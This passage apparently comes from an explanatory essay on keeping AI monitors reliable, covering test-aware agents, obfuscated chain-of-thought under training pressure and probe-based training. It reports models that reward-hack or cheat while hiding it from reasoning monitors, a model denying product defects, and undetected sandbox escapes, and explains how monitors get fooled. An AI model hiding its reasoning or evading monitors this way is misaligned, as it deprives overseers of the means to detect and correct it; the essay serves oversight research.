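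In this experiment, the developers influenced the learned goal without hiding either target, and they needed to label only a small share of the episodes. But the two goals were easy to separate. Cloud and colleagues point out that harmful and useful behaviour often require the same skills, as with hacking and security research. Developers could try to isolate only the disposition to use those skills harmfully. But once they removed the module containing it, the rest of the network would have to handle the situations that module used to handle, and it might behave unpredictably in them.

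### Agents that can recognise a test

The agent that Cloud and colleagues trained for comparison shows how a goal-conflict test can mislead. It lost a point for reaching an observed ghost and gained a point for reaching any other target, including an unobserved ghost. It learned to avoid ghosts under observation and to go to the nearest target otherwise, so it would have passed any test in which the targets were marked as observed.

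In a grid, a researcher can catch this by changing only the observation markers. Language models are harder to test this way because many details of a prompt might suggest a test, and nobody has a complete list of them. Current models often suspect that they are being tested, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). If a model chooses the intended goal while suspecting a test, its choice is weaker evidence of what it would do in ordinary use than the mouse's choice of cheese is for the mouse. A bad choice is also harder to interpret, since the model may have assumed that nothing in the situation was real.

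## Keeping monitors reliable when explanations are used in training

An agent that recognises a test may behave differently outside it, so developers also examine how it reaches its decisions. They use monitors, which are people or systems that inspect a model's explanations, internal activity or written reasoning for signs of unwanted behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from such evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

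Developers who find a problem this way may be tempted to train the model until the monitor stops reporting it. That training may fix the problem, or it may only make the monitor miss it.

### Two ways to satisfy a penalty

Suppose a model cheats on a share B of its tasks, and its explanations reveal a share c of the cheating. A monitor that reads the explanations detects cheating on a share cB of the tasks. Cheating earns reward, and the developers penalise the square of what the monitor detects, so training maximises

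B − 5(cB)².

The table gives the score before the penalty has changed anything and after each of two responses to it.

| Model | Tasks with cheating | Share of cheating revealed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 100% | 100% | −4 |
| Decision changed | 10% | 100% | 0.05 |
| Explanation changed | 100% | 0% | 1 |

If c stays at 1, the model's best policy is to cheat on 10% of tasks. If training can also change c, its best policy is to cheat on every task and reveal none of it. The penalty depends only on the product cB, so halving how much of the cheating shows (c) lowers the penalty as much as halving the cheating itself (B). Training then favours lowering c, because the model keeps the full reward for cheating.

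Training may not reach that outcome directly. If it adjusts B and c together in small steps from the first row, cheating first falls to a little over 60% of tasks. By then the explanations reveal so little that the penalty no longer outweighs the reward, and cheating climbs back to 100%. Developers who stopped early would see a real drop in cheating. This assumes that B and c are equally easy to change, which may not hold in a real model.

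Obfuscation is a change that makes a monitor's signal look acceptable while the unwanted behaviour remains. It doesn't require a model that intends to deceive anyone. Examples include the step function that passed the 2017 gradient penalty and the network that got around the fixed penalty of Fel and colleagues.

### Goodhart's law and the value of an audit

Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Explanations are useful in audits because they usually show when a model relies on the wrong things. Training on the explanations favours the exceptions, where a model relies on the wrong things but its explanation doesn't show it.

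In an extreme case, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to write short programs that passed the tests it was shown while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. The model cheated in 86.3% of its solutions, according to tests the researchers had held back. The monitor flagged 1.4% of those solutions and 2.9% of the rest.

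Out of 1,000 solutions, 863 are cheats, and the monitor clears 851 of them. It also clears 133 of the other 137. Cheats therefore make up 86.5% of cleared solutions, compared with 86.3% of all solutions, so the monitor's clearance is no evidence that a solution is honest. If the monitor had caught 80% of the cheats with the same rate of false alarms, about 56% of cleared solutions would have been cheats.

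An auditor who saw only the clean readings could not tell these two monitors apart. Distinguishing them requires an independent measure of cheating, which the hidden tests provided here.

### Penalising written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. It is the most readable explanation these systems produce, and developers rely on it heavily to catch misbehaviour.

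In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported an experiment on a reasoning model that was learning programming tasks by reinforcement learning and had begun to exploit flaws in how its work was graded. They used a second language model to check its chain of thought for signs of cheating, and lowered the reward when it found any. Light pressure helped somewhat. Under heavier pressure, the model kept cheating, but its chain of thought stopped revealing that it meant to. The outcome resembles the example with B and c, though that example is far too simple to explain it.

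Google has since published a smaller measurement in the safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any released model, in which whatever assigned the reward could see the chain of thought. Over the run, features of the solutions associated with reward hacking rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

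If those features track the number of hacks, silent hacks roughly quadrupled while hacks the model mentioned fell by only about 10%. In a comparable run where the reward no longer depended on visible reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This comparison makes the result persuasive because it helps rule out unrelated reasons for the reasoning becoming less explicit.

Exposure doesn't always do measurable damage. OpenAI accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during reinforcement learning and later found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside assessment, says the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The three cases are consistent if the damage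 depends on the amount of pressure, but nobody has established how much is safe.

Reasoning can also become less informative when nobody grades it. Anwar and colleagues list several routes that other researchers have found:

- Training on outputs alone can produce obfuscated reasoning that carries over to new tasks.
- Rewarding short reasoning can remove steps that a monitor would have needed.
- Training on documents that describe a monitor, and what happens to models it catches, can lead a model to conceal its reasoning without a single example of concealment.

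### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar and colleagues also tried an objective that does the opposite of an information bottleneck, which penalizes information. Their method rewards the chain of thought for how many bits of information it provides about the output beyond what the prompt already provides. This trains on the chain of thought, but without using a monitor.

To estimate that quantity, they take a prompt x and have the model produce n pairs of reasoning z and output o. The reward for pair i is

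(1/|oᵢ|) × [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))],

where |oᵢ| is the length of the output and π is the probability the model assigns to it. The formula compares how likely the output is after its own reasoning with how likely it is, on average, after all the reasoning sampled for that prompt.

If there are two pairs, and a one-word output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the other pair's reasoning, the average is 0.5 and the reward is log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68 bits. If the reasoning makes no difference and both probabilities are 0.5, the reward is zero. Training also caps the rewards of the most informative quarter of each group, so the pressure to reveal more falls on the reasoning that reveals least.

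A model could earn this reward by using a code, such as starting its reasoning with "First" whenever it was about to cheat and "Next" whenever it wasn't. The reasoning would then predict the output well, but only for a reader who knew the code. The full method therefore adds a constraint on how far the model's outputs after a given piece of reasoning may differ from the original model's, so the model is penalized for changing what "First" leads to. The reward for information adjusts only the reasoning, and the constraint adjusts only the output.

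They applied both versions to the cheating programmer. In the table, recall is the share of cheating solutions that the monitor flags. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the average rates.

| Model | Cheats | Correct programs | Recall | False alarms | Flagged solutions that cheat | Cleared solutions that cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 75% | 86% |
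| Information reward only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 25% | 6% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 78% | 19% |

The information reward alone gave the highest recall, but three out of four alarms were false. Its low rate of cheating is less impressive because more than two thirds of the solutions were neither cheats nor correct. Presumably they failed even the tests the model could see. The full method caught fewer of the remaining cheats but raised few false alarms, and it produced more than four times as many correct programs as the starting model.

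The monitor still missed most of the cheating. Behaviour improved mainly through what Anwar and colleagues call replacement, in which the model switches to different reasoning that already led to honest code. In the alternative, revelation, the model behaves the same but its reasoning exposes the behaviour. They confirmed that replacement was the main cause by swapping reasoning between the old and new models. Changes in how the model wrote code from the same reasoning made little difference.

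Another test started with a customer-support model that had learned from documents to deny product defects and to hide its reasons. The full method reduced denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant conversations and raised the monitor's recall on the remaining denials from 39.5% to 93.1%. Without the constraint, denials disappeared. The constraint keeps a model close to its original behaviour, which is a drawback when that behaviour is bad.

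They also repaired a model whose reasoning had become too short. On hard science questions, the method recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability and kept 80.2% of the savings in length. Monitorability had fallen only slightly, from 3.79 to 3.48, as rated by another language model on a four-point scale.

Results on undamaged models are probably more relevant to ordinary development. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, a monitor's balanced accuracy in predicting whether the answer would be unsafe rose from 60.5% to 70.2%, where guessing would score 50%. A probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, improved from 71.4% to 80.2%. Unsafe answers became less common on two of the three benchmarks and stayed about the same on the third.

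Goodhart's law applies to this objective too, since a rough draft of the answer inside the reasoning would predict the answer very well without exposing any motive for it. Anwar and colleagues checked whether passages of reasoning affect the final answer. Slightly more of the chains contained at least one passage that did, but the differences were within the margins of error and the chains also grew longer. Researchers had deliberately spoiled all the models that were repaired. The gains have not yet been tested under further training or new pressure to evade a monitor.

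### Reasoning that models no longer write down

The monitors in these experiments depend on models needing to reason in writing. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned that the opportunity to monitor this reasoning may be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the opportunity is shrinking, partly because of ordinary progress in AI.

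In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) present the UK AI Security Institute's measurements from testing models before release. They conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A Chinese news report from 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes the study's main results.

In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the earlier models was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads the chain of thought cannot detect a plan that the model makes without writing it down.

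In another test, the researchers told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to do it over tens of thousands of words. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had described models' low control over their reasoning as reassuring. The institute explicitly instructed the models to omit the content and reported no figure for how often they do so unprompted.

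Monitors that read only actions have also become less effective. When the researchers asked models to break out of the weakest of several simulated sandboxes, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of the episodes, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of them overall. The version tested had its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The institute still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out.

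In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI measured two proxies for monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing and how well it can control what it writes. Models that predict text better before further training also reason better without writing, and some changes in architecture improve this ability further. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call both proxies imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

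draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with text prediction and asks every leading developer to publish the same comparison. If the link holds, leaving the chain of thought ungraded protects it from one source of damage but won't keep it informative indefinitely.

### The dispute over interpretability in training

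Researchers can also monitor a model's internal activity, which exists whether or not the model writes anything. They disagree sharply about whether to train models on these readings.

The safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned ones that are harder to detect. In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a rule, which Long quotes in *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique*. Developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the process that produced it or on the technique they use to inspect that process. Mowshowitz argues that developers rely on this inspection to find out when the model misbehaves, and that training on it would hide misbehaviour from them where they most need to detect it.

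Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, wants to do roughly what the rule forbids. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argues that models learn many unintended lessons from training data and that developers should be able to choose which lessons a model learns. For example, a model trained on mathematics solutions written in the style of a pirate gets better at mathematics but also starts talking like a pirate. Interpretability tools can break each training update into labelled parts, so in principle a developer could keep the improvement in mathematics and remove the pirate style.

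Deleting the pirate part of the update fails because the data still reward pirate talk, so the network learns to represent it another way. Goodfire therefore tries to avoid "fighting backprop" by looking for interventions that training does not push the network to get around.

Its best evidence comes from work on reducing hallucinations. A probe reading a frozen copy of the model detects likely falsehoods, and reinforcement learning penalises the model being trained for them. Goodfire reports that this kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. However, hallucinations are a fairly easy case because they appear in the text and don't depend on staying hidden, whereas a plan to deceive the developers would fail if they could see it.

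Critics doubt that such results will extend to the cases that matter most. Benson has raised the concern that training pressure on interpretability tools will degrade them, as Goodhart's law suggests. Others object to leading developers using these tools in training at all, because they want to reserve them for testing whether a model is aligned. Goodfire acknowledges this tension and proposes training with one set of techniques and testing with another, but it describes this and other solutions as hypothetical until they have been thoroughly tested.

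Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in February 2026 that researchers should study training on models' internal activity instead of ruling it out. In Nanda's view, all training optimises a proxy for what developers want, and whether internal activity becomes a less reliable proxy than behaviour under training is an empirical question. Some requirements may be much easier to specify using internal activity, such as acting well for the right reasons and not because someone is watching. Nanda also doubts that interpretability is yet reliable enough as a test to justify reserving it for that use.

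His most useful point is that how robust the probe must be depends on what else the model could learn. If breaking the probe is the only way to do well at the task, the probe has to withstand everything training can do to it. Otherwise, it only has to be harder to break than an acceptable strategy is to learn. In the example with B and c, only cheating earned reward. If an honest strategy had earned nearly as much, the model could have changed its decision and lost little reward.

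### Whether the gradient reaches the part being read

Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, accepts the warning for current language models but argues that the damage depends on what the training signal can change. People feel rewarded when they believe that a distant friend is happy, so something in the brain must read their beliefs and turn them into reward. Byrnes argues that this reward changes what they want without directly rewriting what they believe. Because the reward doesn't directly train the beliefs being read, it creates no direct pressure to make the reading false.

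Suppose a small network has two internal numbers, h₁ and h₂, which are 3 and 0. The network's decision depends on their sum, but a probe reads only h₁. Training that lowers the probe's reading can move the 3 from h₁ to h₂. The probe then reads 0, but the decision stays the same because the sum is still 3. Training can't do this if the penalty can change only how the network uses h₁ and h₂, not the numbers themselves.

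Developers can connect a probe to training in ways that leave different escapes open:

- They can send the gradient through the probe into the model. Training then calculates directly which changes in the internal activity would lower the reading.
- They can use the reading as a reward, with no gradient through the probe. Training can't calculate an escape, but it will reinforce one that the model happens upon.
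- They can run the probe on a frozen copy that reads the model's text. The model can't change the activity being read except by writing something different.

In terms of the earlier example, a frozen copy comes closest to holding c fixed, but the model could still learn to write falsehoods that the copy fails to recognise. Byrnes later qualified his own argument in a similar way, saying that if a deceptive plan that escapes the alarm arises by chance, reward will make it more common.

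Specialists disagree about the middle option, which uses the probe in reinforcement learning. Nanda expects it to do less damage than sending the gradient through the probe. Another participant in the same discussion guessed it would do more, because a direct gradient may defeat only that one probe, while reinforcement learning may teach the model habits that defeat many. An experiment could settle this by training matched models both ways and then fitting new probes to each.

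Nanda also worries more about probes that developers refit during training than about frozen ones. Training against a frozen probe may leave the concept readable by a new probe, whereas refitting continues the training until no probe can find the concept. This concern would apply to the method of Fel and colleagues, who kept recalculating their background direction during training. Refitting made their penalty more thorough, but it may also remove more of the evidence an auditor would want.

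Language models have no known division between beliefs and desires, so Byrnes's scheme can't be applied to them directly. Cloud and colleagues' gradient routing, which controls which parts of a network each training example can change, might help create such a division. It is not known whether it could do so without making the model much less capable.

### Choosing what to train on and what to hold out

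Training interferes least with audits when it uses a signal that no audit needs. If hidden tests can identify programs that cheat, developers can reward programs that pass them without training on the model's reasoning. They can also change the training data, for example by adding levels where the coin lies away from the right-hand end. Neither remedy rewards the model for changing its explanations, though Anwar and colleagues' list shows that the explanations can still change as a side effect.

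When no such signal exists, developers may decide it is worth giving up one kind of explanation. They should then choose it deliberately, prefer a frozen copy to a live reading, and record everything that contributed to the reward. OpenAI's accidental grading shows that a policy against training on reasoning also needs a way to check that everyone is following it.

A held-out monitor is one whose readings were never used in training, even indirectly. If developers use a monitor's readings to choose the penalty's weight, or stop training when the readings look best, the monitor is no longer held out, because they are selecting for models that score well on it.

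Retraining and auditing until a model passes has the same effect. Suppose 99% of training runs produce a model that cheats, and the monitor clears every honest model but also 5% of the cheating ones. A model from a single run would fail its audit about 94% of the time, which would reveal that something was wrong. Developers who keep retraining will eventually get a model that passes, but there is an 83% chance that it cheats. They should count the failed audits as evidence and treat repeated failure as a fault in the training process.

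The held-out monitor must also fail for different reasons than the monitor used in training. Two monitors that each miss 10% of the cheating will both miss only 1% of it if their misses are independent, but can both miss up to 10% if they depend on the same signal. Monitors with different names or developers aren't necessarily independent. In image classifiers, correcting one gradient-based explanation mostly improved other explanations that also use gradients, so gradient-based explanations would make poor held-out monitors for each other.

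A monitor that reads a different kind of evidence is a better start. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes, distinguish monitors by what they can read. One reads only the inputs and the chain of thought, so its recall measures how much incriminating information the reasoning contains. A developer who had trained on reasoning could keep a monitor of actions, a probe, or both out of training. Goodfire suggests training with tools that take little compute and reserving slower, more powerful ones for testing, such as AI agents that investigate a model over a long period. It also acknowledges that today's most successful tools share assumptions about how networks represent concepts, so a model that came to violate those assumptions could make them all fail at once.

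A held-out monitor's independence is of little use if the monitor detects little misbehaviour. Developers can test it on cases they have confirmed by other means, such as hidden tests, and should do so on the final model, because training may have changed what the monitor reads. Even if it catches all of 50 known cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%, and misbehaviour that the other methods missed may also be harder for the monitor to detect.

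Once developers train on a monitor's readings, they should stop counting it as held out. The forum post *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes running evaluations on the version of the model from just before that training, and releasing that version alongside the new one. Evaluating the older version can reveal problems that were already present but not any the model learned afterwards, so developers still need a held-out monitor.

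A monitor can need replacing even if nobody has trained on it. In Google's small run, hacks became more common in the solutions while mentions of them became rarer in the reasoning. That pattern may be a warning sign, so developers can track both rates and investigate when they diverge. They should also measure recall again for each new model, since a monitor that worked on a model limited to 6 minutes of work without writing may miss much more on one that can do 40.

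Developers can keep running a monitor that is no longer held out from training. Its alarms may still be worth following up. With the full method of Anwar and colleagues, for example, about 78% of the flagged programs were cheats. But developers can no longer rely on the absence of an alarm as evidence that nothing is wrong.
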